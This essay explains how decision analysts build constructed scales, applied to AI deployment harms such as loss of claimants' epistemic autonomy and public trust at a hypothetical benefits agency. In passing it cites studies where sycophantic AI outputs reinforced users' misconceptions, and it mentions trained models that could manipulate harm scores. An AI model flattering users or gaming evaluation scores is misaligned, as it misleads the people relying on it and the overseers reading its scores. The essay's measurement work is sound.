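# Constructed scales for judging AI deployment harms that have no natural unit

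## What a constructed scale is and when a deployment decision needs one

A constructed scale is a set of described levels, written for a particular decision, that lets people judge how far an option achieves an aim that has no natural unit. Such scales are a tool of decision analysis, which breaks a hard choice into what the decision maker wants, what each option would probably cause, and how much each result matters. In the 1970s, analysts wrote them for damage to landscapes and wildlife. Organisations that deploy AI systems face similar harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars. For example, people who rely on a system may get worse at judging for themselves, and a public body may lose trust.

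In a hypothetical case, the director of a benefits agency must choose how to answer claimants' questions. Under option A, an AI adviser answers all claimants. Under option B, the adviser cites sources and refers claimants to staff. Under option C, only staff answer. The agency can easily measure speed in days from question to answer, and its finance office can estimate the cost of each option in dollars. The director also worries that claimants who used to read their own decision letters and ask why may start to accept whatever the adviser tells them, and that the public may come to trust the agency less, or more than it deserves. Unlike speed and cost, these two effects have no natural unit of measurement.

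### Objectives, attributes and three kinds of measure

An objective is something the decision maker wants more or less of. Examples are faster answers and less loss of claimants' independent judgement. An attribute measures how far an option achieves an objective. Keeney (1975) calls it a measurement scale in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, an early survey of the field.

Attributes come in three kinds, and someone looking for a flat is likely to use all of them. Rent is a natural attribute, a measure in common use that directly counts what the flat-hunter cares about, here cost. The flat-hunter cannot count disturbed nights before moving in, so they use a proxy attribute, an indirect measure such as the distance to the nearest main road. Privacy has no unit, but the flat-hunter can write down levels for it. At level 0 the neighbours can see into every room, at level 1 they can see into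 the kitchen only, and at level 2 they cannot see in. These levels form a constructed scale, and each description is an anchor, the text or example that fixes what one level means.

The same three kinds appear in public decisions. Baecher (1975), in *Comments on Decision Objectives and Attributes for the Nuclear Siting Study*, gives the amount of heat dispersed into a river as a natural attribute of waste heat, and the concentration of a pollutant as a common proxy for illness, which is harder to measure. Even natural attributes involve a choice, since the number of deaths and the expected length of life both look like obvious measures of a health hazard but produce different scales. Where neither a natural attribute nor a proxy existed, Baecher used a "subjective index", with, for example, 0 for the least flexible plan, 1 for the most flexible and the rest somewhere between. This index falls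 short of a constructed scale because the levels between 0 and 1 have no descriptions, so a second person can't check why a plan got 0.6.

The US Department of Energy (1986) printed a fuller example in its analysis of five possible sites for the country's first nuclear-waste repository. The department preferred natural scales, such as millions of dollars for cost, and constructed a measure where an impact was intangible. Its illustration, which it adapted from an earlier book by Keeney, covers biological damage:

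| Level | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | No productive wetland lost; no members of a rare species present |
| 1 | 320 acres of wetland lost; no members of a rare species present |
| 2 | 640 acres lost and no rare species present, or no wetland lost and 30 members of a rare species present |
| 3 | No wetland lost; 50 members of a rare species present |
| 4 | 640 acres lost; 40 members of a rare species present |
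| 5 | 640 acres lost; 50 members of a rare species present |

The anchors are specific enough that a biologist could check every one on the ground. But level 2 contains a value judgement that a hurried reader may miss, which is that losing 640 acres of wetland is as bad as building where 30 members of a rare species live. Writing a constructed scale often requires such judgements, and it is better to make them in print.

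Natural scales have a clear advantage in consistency. Two people who measure stream flow should get the same number, as the Conservation Gateway, a website for conservation planners, points out. A constructed scale relies on its anchors to produce that agreement, and they may not. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) complain that people typically think too little about which attribute to choose. They offer five tests of a good attribute, including that it be unambiguous and understandable.

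### Why a 3 is not three times a 1

Once levels have numbers, people add and average them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) set out which calculations are legitimate on which scales. An ordinal scale ranks its levels, but the gaps between them need not be equal. A geologist can rank minerals by hardness, for example, without knowing how much harder each is than the last. Any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well, so levels 1, 2 and 3 could be renumbered 1, 2 and 10. The top number would then be ten times the bottom one instead of three times, even though the levels still described the same things.

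The numbers assigned to an ordinal scale's levels can reverse a decision based on average scores. Suppose a rater, the person or language model that assigns cases to levels, scores two cases under each of two policies. Under the first policy, one case lands on level 1 and the other on level 3. Under the second, both land on level 2, so both policies average 2. If the levels are instead numbered 1, 2 and 10, the first policy averages 5.5 and the second 2, so the first looks much more harmful. If they are numbered 1, 9 and 10, the averages are 5.5 and 9, so the first looks much less harmful. All three numberings keep the levels in the same order, which is all that an ordinal scale fixes.

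Stevens thought averages of ordinal scores were often useful, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the gaps between scores are unequal. On scales of harm, the gaps can be very unequal. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, reprints an early constructed scale that Kalelkar, Partridge and Brooks wrote in 1974 to compare ways of transporting hazardous chemicals. It starts at no effect, followed by harmless residue such as spilt sugar or grain, then bad smells, then removable residue such as oil. Several grades of leaf damage and animal deaths follow. At the top, the spill has sterilised the land and no forest will grow back. An average counts each step as one point, even though the step from spilt sugar to a bad smell is trivial and the last step, from dead plants and animals to land that will never recover, is enormous.

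On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal gaps stand for equal differences. A rise from 10°C to 20°C equals a rise from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both are rises of 18 degrees. But 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio is no longer two, because the zero on each scale is only a convention. An interval scale therefore justifies comparing gaps, but does not by itself justify claiming that a 3 is three times a 1.

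The benefits agency's levels begin as an ordinal scale, so the labels show which levels are worse but not by how much. Before the agency can say that the fall from level 0 to level 3 is five times as bad as the fall from level 0 to level 1, somebody has to judge how much worse each step is and record those judgments in a value function, a rule that turns levels into numbers whose differences can be compared.

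### Where the method came from

The theory grew out of work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that anyone who accepts a few axioms about rational preference should choose the option with the highest expected utility. This was hard to apply in practice because most real decisions have several conflicting objectives, and in 1975 Ralph Keeney called measuring the decision maker's preferences the weakest link in the procedure. Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the standard treatment in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* in 1976.

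Keeney and Raiffa had already tried the approach in 1971, when they and Richard de Neufville helped Mexico's Ministry of Public Works compare strategies for developing Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. Their first model covered capacity, cost, safety, social disruption, noise and access time. A second model added political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course. According to Keeney, the work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendation, but its effect on the final decision was unclear.

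Studies of siting and pollution led analysts to consider more harms that have no natural unit. In Baecher's scheme for nuclear siting, five of the eight objectives had only a subjective measure, including ecosystem disruption, ugliness and the risk of a strong political reaction. Baecher thought analysts were forced into using such measures. Keeney, writing a month later, wanted analysts to become more willing to construct them, and better at it. A decade later, the Department of Energy had constructed measures for aesthetic, cultural, biological and socioeconomic harm in an analysis that also counted fatalities and dollars. The stakes were high, as Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) put the cost of exploring a single chosen site at up to $1 billion in the journal version, *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*.

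A later critique of the repository study, *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, points out that experts from the department and its contractors drew up the constructed scales, and that the value judgements came from interviews with five of the department's own managers. This is a fair worry, and it applies to any agency that scores its own plans. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) recommend that the analyst convene three to ten groups of stakeholders, each with three to seven members, and ask them what they value before anyone measures anything. At the benefits agency, claimants would be an obvious group to invite.

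### What happens without a scale

The easiest way to handle a harm that has no unit is to leave it out, but the choice of objectives and attributes largely determines the conclusion, as Baecher observed. Baecher still came close to leaving out aesthetic impact, remarking that it might prove difficult, but that decision makers would probably give it little weight and so "for the present it may be of little importance". Perhaps Baecher was right about the decision makers, but leaving out a harm can change which option they choose. If the director of the benefits agency compares the three options on days and dollars alone, a fast and cheap adviser wins, whatever its effect on claimants' judgement.

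A director who only bears the harm in mind may overlook it, though some directors would not. Gregory and colleagues review experiments in which people who made an overall judgement of something complicated used fewer pieces of information than they said they did, usually without noticing. They warn that people tend to overlook aspects nobody has listed. They propose listing the aspects, describing each option on each one, and only then combining them.

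To price the harm instead, the agency would need people to have a dollar value for it in mind, and Gregory and colleagues doubt that they do. They cite a 1979 experiment in which Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how many times more or less serious for society a death from a given cause was than a fixed loss of money. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000 and another with a loss of $10,000. If people had held a dollar value in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger, but the two groups gave nearly identical answers. For a death from alcohol the averages were 0.91 and 0.89, and over all 34 causes the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.94. The implied dollar values therefore differed by a factor of about 100. Gregory and colleagues concede that other explanations are possible, but the pattern suits a constructed scale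 fairly well, because people could say consistently which deaths were worse, and a constructed scale uses that kind of comparison without requiring a price.

More often, people measure an available number instead of the harm itself. In a siting study for nuclear plants in the north-western United States, one objective was to limit damage to salmon and related fish, and the obvious attribute was the number killed. Keeney explains that this number was misleading because losing 1,000 fish from a stream of 1,000 wipes out a population with its own genetic line, while losing 1,000 from a stream of 50,000 does not. The percentage killed was also inadequate on its own. For streams with fewer than 100,000 fish, the analysts combined the percentage killed with the size of the population.

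The benefits agency probably already collects proxy measures such as satisfaction scores and complaint counts. Both could improve under option A only because claimants who no longer check the adviser's answers notice fewer errors to complain about.

The agency needs a constructed scale only for a harm that matters to the decision, that plausibly differs between the options, and for which it has no natural attribute or proxy it can defend. Speed doesn't need one because it can be measured in days. If staff alone turned out to be faster and cheaper than either AI adviser, the director could choose option C without measuring anyone's judgement. Baecher similarly advised the team to leave open whether the disruption that an accident in transport might cause needed its own measure until the assessment showed how much it mattered.

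When the agency does need a scale, it first defines the harm, then chooses the kind of measure and borrows what it can from existing AI rubrics. It writes the levels and tests them on real cases. It then assigns a value to each level, sets the rule that ties a score to a deployment decision, and protects the scores from manipulation by people and trained models that would gain from it.

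## Defining the harm before measuring it

Two people can agree that an AI adviser would erode claimants' epistemic autonomy and still have different harms in mind. One may picture a claimant who can no longer understand a decision letter, and the other a claimant who could understand it but no longer opens it. Before the benefits agency writes the levels of its scale, it has to turn "epistemic autonomy" into an objective by deciding why the loss matters, what counts as a loss, who suffers it, over what period, and compared with what.

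### Asking why until the answer is an end in itself

Analysts usually ask why a proposed objective matters, and keep asking until they reach something that matters for its own sake. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, call this a fundamental objective. A means objective is something people want only because it leads to something else. The same objective can be either, depending on the person. Some students want knowledge only because it may bring a pay rise, while others value the knowledge itself.

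Suppose someone at the benefits agency proposes that more claimants should open the sources the adviser cites. A claimant who reads a source may notice that the answer doesn't fit their case, and can then dispute a wrong decision and get the money due to them. If that is the only reason for the proposal, the end is correct payment, which the agency can measure in dollars without a constructed scale. But the director may also think that people should be able to understand and question decisions that govern their lives, even when every payment is right. To test this, the director can imagine an adviser that never makes a mistake. If it would still be a loss for claimants to stop judging for themselves, independent judgement is an end in itself.

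The agency may hold both ends, but it shouldn't also score whether claimants open sources, because that would count the same effect twice. Means objectives are more useful for inventing options, as Bond and colleagues point out. For example, wanting claimants to open sources might lead someone to design option B, in which the adviser cites them.

People often leave out important objectives when asked to list them only once. Bond and colleagues had MBA students list everything that mattered in choosing a business school, then showed them a master list of 28 objectives and asked which were relevant. The 62 students who completed the task properly had listed 7.4 objectives on average. They then ticked 13.6 on the master list, and 7.6 of these matched nothing they had written down. Ticking a box is easy, so some of the additions may not have mattered much to them. Still, 71% of the students had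 left out at least one objective that they later ranked in their top five. When the agency consults claimants, it should let them write their own list first and then show them a longer one.

### Whether relying on an expert is a loss

Philosophers agree that epistemic autonomy involves thinking for oneself, but they disagree about how much reliance on others it allows. In their *Introduction* to a volume on the subject, Matheson and Lougheed quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of a supposed ideal, a person who "takes no one else's word for anything". For Sandy Goldberg, an autonomous person decides based on reasons that they possess, understand and could explain if asked. On either account, a claimant who simply takes a welfare lawyer's word gives up some autonomy.

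Fricker does not recommend the ideal, and thinks that anyone like us who tried to live by it would be paranoid or irrational. John Hardwig expected that pursuing it in every area would leave him with crude and unreliable beliefs. The ideal would also work badly for the benefits agency. Claimants under option C take the word of staff, so the agency would have to count its ordinary service as a harm.

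Other accounts of autonomy allow some reliance on others. Nathan King places autonomy between servility, in which people hand over all their thinking to others, and isolation, in which they ignore what others know. Thomas Scanlon holds that an autonomous person may rely on someone else's judgement, but must have independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and must weigh it against contrary evidence.

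A layperson can have such reasons without understanding the subject. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, distinguishes direct autonomy, which means understanding the arguments oneself, from delegational autonomy, which means working out whom to trust when one can't. Few passengers can check an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. If crashes became common, passengers who trusted the engineers for that reason would know to stop trusting them. People who accept any claim to authority at face value would have no such reason to stop, and Nguyen calls this complete intellectual servility.

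A further dispute concerns what people should do with their own reasons once they have found a good authority. Zagzebski (2017) argues in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that if I judge someone more likely than I am to get the truth on a question, their testimony should replace my reasons for and against the answer. My reasons may still support other beliefs, but they no longer count on this question. The case for this view rests on track records. Suppose an adviser answers 95 of every 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a claimant answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the adviser is right about eight times out of nine, so a claimant who overrules the adviser on a hunch will usually be wrong.

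Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems are authorities but thinks people should add an AI system's output to their own reasons instead of replacing those reasons with it. Users may assume that a system with a good record has already accounted for what they know, and its output may show none of the hesitation that would warn them otherwise. Lange would have users defer by default, but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations: when the question falls outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and when the user knows something the system plausibly didn't take into account.

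In practice the two views are closer than they sound, because both leave the claimant to judge whether the adviser deserves to be relied on. A claimant who knows that their working hours changed last month, and that the adviser has only the old figure, has a reason to doubt its answer. Lange would tell them not to defer. On Zagzebski's view, they could reach the same result by concluding that the adviser is no better placed than they are to answer this question.

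The agency can therefore define epistemic autonomy as a person's ability to form beliefs and judgements through their own reasoning, including reasoned choices about whom to rely on. This definition rejects the strict ideal but leaves open whether deferring on moral questions differs from deferring on factual ones. As Matheson and Lougheed note, hardly anyone objects to deferring to an archaeologist about the age of an artefact, but some philosophers object to deferring on moral questions. A claimant may lose no autonomy by letting the adviser settle a filing deadline, but may lose a good deal by letting it settle whether an appeal is worth the strain on their family.

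Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, would replace the word "autonomy" with "intellectual interdependence", because good thinking is mostly thinking with others and praise for autonomy lends support to people who urge everyone to "do your own research". The agency could keep the familiar term and still heed his warning by ensuring that its scale never rewards a claimant for ignoring sound advice.

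### Lost capacity, distorted beliefs and judgements handed over

A claimant loses capacity when they could once work out what a decision letter meant and no longer can. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) cites recent studies that link heavy use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking, particularly among younger users and when the tools are used without structure.

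The link between AI use and weaker critical thinking may not be causal, since people who think less critically may also lean on AI more. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also warns about AI's effects on critical thinking and memory. Design matters too, because an AI system that gives students finished answers can weaken their sense of responsibility for what they know, while one that questions them and asks for justification can strengthen it.

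Claimants may instead reason as well as before, but from false beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic outputs, which flatter or agree with the user, reinforced people's misconceptions during problem-solving. It also presents Marchegiani's argument that conversations with AI systems are likely to undermine autonomy, because they are likely to make users falsely believe that the systems have human-like attributes, and such beliefs weaken the link between what users intend and what they do. For example, a claimant who thinks the adviser is on their side may not file the appeal they intended to. The agency can check whether the adviser produces such beliefs by asking claimants what they believe about it. The claim that false beliefs reduce autonomy needs a limit, because if every false belief counted, the scale would merely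 measure the adviser's accuracy. The agency could count only false beliefs that change whom claimants rely on or stop them acting on their own aims.

A claimant can also keep the capacity, hold true beliefs and still hand over the judgement. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, draws on Catherine Elgin's view that responsible judgement requires people to be the source of their own conclusions. On this view, a system that supplies a verified conclusion, even an accurate one, has replaced the user's agency. But Elgin does not equate autonomy with working alone. Under the agency's definition, handing over a judgement counts as a loss only if the claimant has no good reason to rely on the adviser.

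These losses need separate objectives because one can change without the others. Someone may hand over judgements for a year and still be able to make them, and an adviser that corrects a false belief may also discourage practice. The writers of a single scale would have to decide how many distorted beliefs equal a given loss of capacity, much as the wetland scale equated lost acres with rare species. The agency might start with judgements handed over, where options A and B plausibly differ most.

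### Trust and trustworthiness

The director's other worry is public trust in the agency. Norris (2022), in *In Praise of Skepticism*, compares how far people trust a government with how competent, honest and impartial it is. Applied to the agency, the comparison gives four cases:

| | The public trusts the agency | The public distrusts the agency |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency deserves trust** | Warranted trust | Cynicism |
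| **The agency does not deserve trust** | Credulity | Warranted distrust |

Suppose the adviser starts giving wrong answers, claimants notice, and trust falls. The wrong answers are a harm, but the fall in trust is not another, because people protect themselves when they stop relying on bad answers. If the adviser's polite manner keeps trust high instead, claimants keep acting on the errors and end up worse off. The philosopher Onora O'Neill said in the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well, though misplaced trust can be valuable to anyone who wants to dupe them.

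Public trust may be useful in its own right, for example by making governments legitimate and helping people act together. If trust collapses, eligible people may stop applying for benefits. The agency can make reducing the number of eligible people who go without benefits a separate objective, and count the people affected. Its trust objective should be to narrow the gap between the trust people place in it and the trust it deserves. People can trust an agency too much or too little, and Norris, using surveys from more than 100 societies, concludes that they commonly underestimate the risks of credulity. A survey that asks only how much people trust the agency can't show whether they trust it too much or too little.

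### Who, for how long and compared with what

Advice is supposed to change people, so a change in claimants is not in itself evidence of harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that an assessment has to specify an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to AI use, which involves choosing a duration and a baseline.

The definition also has to specify whose outcome is being measured. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little difference for the rest, a pattern that an average would have hidden. At the benefits agency, claimants who used to read their letters closely could lose that habit, while those who struggle with official English may be able to question a decision for the first time. The agency should name such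 groups before it collects data, since a search through enough subgroups will probably turn up one that appears harmed only by chance.

A period of one year would cover a typical claimant's renewal and give habits time to change. The comparison is harder to choose. *AI in Public Decision-Making* (de Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) describes two accounts of harm. On a counterfactual account, an AI decision to end someone's benefits harms them if they would have been better off without that decision. On a causal account, it harms them if it directly reduces their well-being, with no need to imagine an alternative. The counterfactual account suits the director, who must choose between options and can ask how claimants would fare under option C.

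### Separating the adviser's effect from the trend

Claimants' judgement may weaken under option C as well, because many of them use chatbots at home. In a hypothetical case, 40 of every 100 claimants could find a mistake in a sample decision letter before launch. A year later, 30 could do so in offices with option A and 36 in offices that kept option C. The number fell by ten under option A, but it would probably have fallen by four anyway, so the adviser accounts for the other six. This subtraction works only if the two sets of offices would otherwise have followed the same trend. Influence can also run both ways. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who grows isolated while using an assistant, where the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, responding to it, or both.

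de Fine Licht and Folland argue that a harm weighs less against an action if it would have happened regardless. This is reasonable for a single decision but risky as a general policy. If the benefits agency, the tax office and the banks each treat the decline as something the others will cause anyway, none of them counts it. Repeated comparisons with the present cause a similar problem over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that judging models by marginal risk, the risk they add to what already exists, can become a slippery slope on which progressively more dangerous models seem acceptable. If the agency resets its baseline from 40 to 30 before upgrading the adviser, the first ten points disappear from its records. It should keep reporting the original 40 beside the current comparison.

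### Harm that builds up from trivial events

No single conversation with the adviser is likely to damage anyone's judgement. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten incidents through a set of criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. One question was whether the harm would have occurred but for the AI. For psychological harm from conversations with chatbots, they could not answer it at the level of an individual interaction. They had a related problem with sexual and other non-consensual deepfakes

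 made with the chatbot Grok, which at the peak appeared at a rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might score only 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while the pattern across millions of images would reach 4 or 5.

They handled such cases by grouping incidents that share a root cause and judging the group. The agency can similarly score a claimant's year instead of each conversation. It can't simply add up conversation scores, because order and repetition matter. As Li and colleagues point out, a repeated answer can come to seem more credible, and a later response can correct an earlier mistake.

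Some harms never form an incident. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for mild, continuing harms across a large population that have no clear start or end, such as the disempowerment that Anthropic has looked for in conversations with its Claude models. They propose tracking these harms as banks track fraud losses, by comparing them with a baseline and acting when they exceed a set tolerance. This method detects abnormal change, so it would miss a serious harm that was present from the start and stayed constant. The agency therefore needs to know how bad the level of harm is as well as whether it has changed.

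### From a broad idea to a score

With these choices made, the agency has to write them down in a form that other people can check. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science that separates four levels of measurement. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term. The systematised concept is the explicit definition chosen from that range, including what an observer would see and how the observations combine. The instrument is whatever produces the measurements, such as a questionnaire or instructions to raters, and the scores are the results. For judgements handed over to the adviser, the levels might look like this:

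| Level | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by epistemic autonomy, from Fricker's self-reliant ideal to Scanlon's reasoned deference |
| Systematised concept | Over a year, how far a claimant acts on answers about their entitlement without a good reason to rely on the source |
| Instrument | Interview questions, the anchors of the scale, and instructions to raters |
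| Scores | The level that raters assign to each claimant in the sample |

The systematised concept also needs indicators, the observable signs that raters will look for. One could be whether the claimant can explain why they relied on an answer. Another could be whether they compared the answer with what they knew about their own case.

Developers of AI tests often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both had only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped to build them had to decide whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts. The agency's raters would have the same difficulty if they were told to score "loss of autonomy" from 0 to 4. One might count every claimant who took the adviser's word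 as having lost autonomy, and another only those who had no reason to trust it.

Writing the definition separately also lets people without technical training object to it. In an evaluation of text that demeans social groups, Wallach and colleagues found that their list of linguistic patterns omitted calling disabled people "inspirational". A disabled person could point out that omission without reading any code. A claimant could tell the agency, for example, that its indicators omit being too frightened of losing benefits to question an answer.

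The rule for combining indicators belongs in the definition too, because it can change the result. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes measurement trees, which show how the parts of a concept combine into a whole. In one of its examples, one part has scores of 1 and 3 and the other has scores of 2 and 2. If each step takes the average, the overall score is 2; if each step takes the maximum, it is 3. The agency's levels are only ordinal, so averaging them would assume equal gaps between levels, which nobody has established. Taking the maximum avoids that assumption, but it still assumes that a 3 on one part is as bad as a 3 on the other.

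### Whether the concept is too contested to measure

Philosophers still disagree about whether deference reduces people's autonomy, so the agency takes a side when it scores this harm, and a score of 2 doesn't show that disagreement. Wallach and colleagues accept that such concepts are contested, but argue that stating one's assumptions makes it easier for others to question them. The agency would also take a side if it refused to measure the harm, because leaving it out gives it no weight.

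Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, try to avoid such disputes by measuring capabilities, an approach they take from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. People with different ideas of a good life may still agree on what everyone should be able to do. This helps with lost capacity, because under almost any account of autonomy, claimants should be able to question a decision. It helps less when claimants hand over judgements, because they keep the ability but don't use it.

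The reply to the sceptic also depends on who sees the definition and when. Wallach and colleagues warn that groups consulted only after the definition has taken shape may still feel excluded. The agency should show claimants a draft before it scores anything. It can also have raters score the same cases under a stricter definition, such as Goldberg's, which requires claimants to be able to explain both the reasons for an answer and their reasons for trusting its source. If the three options rank in the same order under both definitions, the dispute does not affect their ranking on this objective. If the order changes, the director has to choose a definition and justify it.

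## Choosing between a natural measure, a proxy and a constructed scale

Once the benefits agency has defined the harm, it may still not need to write a scale. If it tries out option B, it can use its logs to count how often claimants open the sources that the adviser cites. It can also survey people about how much they trust the agency. Both figures cost less than paying raters to interview claimants. Whether either is an adequate proxy for the harm depends on what it leaves out and on how people treat it when they weigh it against cost.

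### Five tests of an attribute

Keeney and Gregory want an attribute to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. *Problem Structuring for MCDA* (Franco and Montibeller, 2011), a guide to setting up decisions with several objectives, briefly defines each property.

An attribute is unambiguous if what an option does is clearly related to how the attribute describes it. *Objectives Step of PrOACT*, Thompson's set of lecture slides on natural resources, presents an ambiguous scale for wetland development. Level 1 means no loss of riverside land and fewer than 300 acres of estuary restored, and level 2 means no loss of either habitat. A plan that loses nothing and restores 100 acres fits both levels, so two raters who agree on every fact could give it different scores.

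A comprehensive attribute covers the full range of consequences the options could have. Another of Thompson's scales, which grades stands of hemlock trees by mortality and foliage loss, does not. Level 2 is mortality below 10% with foliage loss of 11–20%, and level 3 is mortality of 11–25% with foliage loss of 21–50%. A stand with 5% mortality and 40% foliage loss fits no level. An insect that strips trees long before it kills them would produce many such stands.

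The levels of a direct attribute describe the consequence itself. Thompson offers the number of yawns as a proxy for students' boredom. This proxy could mislead because tired students yawn through lectures they enjoy, and bored ones may look at their phones instead.

An attribute is operational if people can get the information it requires and use it to make trade-offs. For damage to ecosystems, Baecher suggested an index of diversity, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the animals counted that belong to species i. With natural logarithms, a site with four equally common species scores 1.39, while a site where one species makes up 97% of the animals and three others make up 1% each scores 0.17. The index is easy to calculate, but analysts would have to forecast the population of every species around a plant before it was built. If this proved too hard, Baecher was willing to use the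 population of a single species instead. The index also uses only shares, so it would not change if the plant killed half the animals of every species.

Finally, decision makers should be able to understand what an attribute's levels mean and explain them to other people. Radiation dose fails this test for most of the public, who don't know whether five millirem a year is a lot. Baecher thought people would need training in how dose relates to illness and death before they could say how much a given dose mattered to them.

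The tests can conflict. Thompson measures hunters' satisfaction by the number of animals killed per permit. Anyone can check that number, but it misses hunters who killed nothing and still enjoyed the day. For anglers, the slides use a rating from 1, very unsatisfied, to 5, very satisfied. The rating is more direct, but two equally happy anglers may give different numbers. Choosing between a proxy and a constructed scale often means deciding whether it matters more to have a figure people can agree on or one that directly describes what they care about.

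### An order of preference

Franco and Montibeller ask separately whether an attribute measures the objective directly and whether its unit is natural or constructed. The usual three labels combine these questions. In their example, a company is choosing where to build a plant. Logistics costs in dollars are direct and natural. The availability of skilled labour is direct but constructed, with levels that range from a wide supply of workers from similar plants nearby to having to train every new employee. The number of months that a planning application takes has a natural unit but is only a proxy for the company's concern about planning permission.

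They advise analysts to prefer a direct attribute to a proxy whenever possible. Analysts can often split an objective that has no direct attribute into parts that do, as long as they don't split it too far. A natural attribute is typically better than a constructed one if it gives decision makers a clear way to assess the options.

Splitting the objective lets the benefits agency measure lost capacity, at least in part, by counting how many claimants can find a mistake in a sample decision letter. Handing over judgement is harder to count because it depends on the claimant's reasons. The agency could split it again, into judgements about deadlines, payments and appeals, but each part would still depend on reasons, and the director would have three results to weigh instead of one. Handing over judgement is therefore a candidate for a constructed scale.

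Baecher ranked the choices differently, putting any usable proxy ahead of a subjective index. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because those indices had no described levels between their end points, and a checkable proxy is probably safer than a scale of that kind. Well-written anchors remove much of the proxy's advantage, but an agency that won't take the time to write and test them may be better off with the proxy.

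### How people value a proxy

A proxy can be accurate and still mislead the person who uses it. Keeney and Raiffa argued in 1976 that valuing a proxy requires complicated inferences, perhaps too complicated for people to make consistently. Someone who cares about illness but sees only emissions has to consider every level of illness that a given level of emissions might cause, judge how bad each would be, and weight each judgement by its probability:

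value of (cost, emissions) = Σ P(illness | emissions) × value of (cost, illness)

Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, tested whether people give a proxy the right weight. Each participant made two sets of judgements about pollution-control options, one where the options differed in cost and the illness caused by pollution, and one where they differed in cost and emissions, an indirect measure of illness. The researchers used each participant's answers about illness to work out how much weight that person should have given to emissions under expected utility theory. Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than that. The bias was large and led to a substantial loss of expected utility in a simulated policy decision. Because the same people made both sets of judgements, the result can't be due to one group caring more about health than another.

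The researchers compared three possible explanations, which they called the best guess, worst case and relative importance models. Judging by their names, the first two describe people replacing the uncertain illness with a single figure, either the most likely or the worst. The evidence strongly favoured relative importance. On this account, people weight the proxy according to a general attitude, such as that health matters more than money, rather than working out how much cost they would accept for a given cut in emissions.

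Valuing a proxy as if it were the outcome itself can be costly. Suppose a town would pay $10 million to prevent 1,000 cases of illness, or $10,000 a case. Cutting a local plant's emissions from the highest level to the lowest would prevent only 400 of those cases, because the other 600 have different causes, so the whole cut is worth $4 million. An official who applies the $10 million figure for health to emissions would approve a $7 million filter to make that cut, and the town would lose $3 million.

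The experiment was about pollution, but the explanation isn't specific to pollution. A director who believes independent judgement matters a great deal could put a heavy weight on the number of sources claimants open, even if opening more sources hardly changed which answers they relied on. The mistake would also be harder for the director to correct than for the town, because nobody yet knows how opening sources relates to unfounded reliance.

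Baecher proposed asking people to value the outcome and having experts estimate the probabilities that link the proxy to it. People have stronger feelings about illness and death than about doses, and can put them into words more easily. Their preferences about outcomes should also last longer. National radiation standards changed as scientists learned more about the effects of exposure, but Baecher doubted that people's feelings about illness and death had changed nearly as much. If the agency learns next year that opening sources does little good, it can update the link and keep the director's value judgements. Baecher allowed analysts to value a dose directly if the decision maker already had a feeling for what it meant.

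An average proxy score can also conceal part of the harm. Baecher showed that the expected harm from an uncertain accident generally differs from the harm of the average dose, unless harm rises linearly with dose. Suppose ten claimants each act on one unfounded answer under one option, while under another a single claimant acts on ten and the other nine act on none. Both options average one answer per claimant, but acting on one bad answer may mean filling in a form again, while acting on ten may mean losing a home. Baecher also kept the highest individual exposure separate from the population's total exposure, because the first concerns fairness and the second concerns overall benefit.

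### Starting from the measures already on the dashboard

The director may receive a list of measures before anyone has discussed objectives. A supplier's dashboard might show satisfaction, sources opened, repeat questions, complaints and time spent on each answer. The quick way to combine these measures is to give each one a weight and add them up. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* (Butler, Dyer and Jia, 2006) examines a slower way, in which the decision maker works out which objectives lie behind the measures, uses the measures to predict how each option performs on those objectives, and then weighs the objectives.

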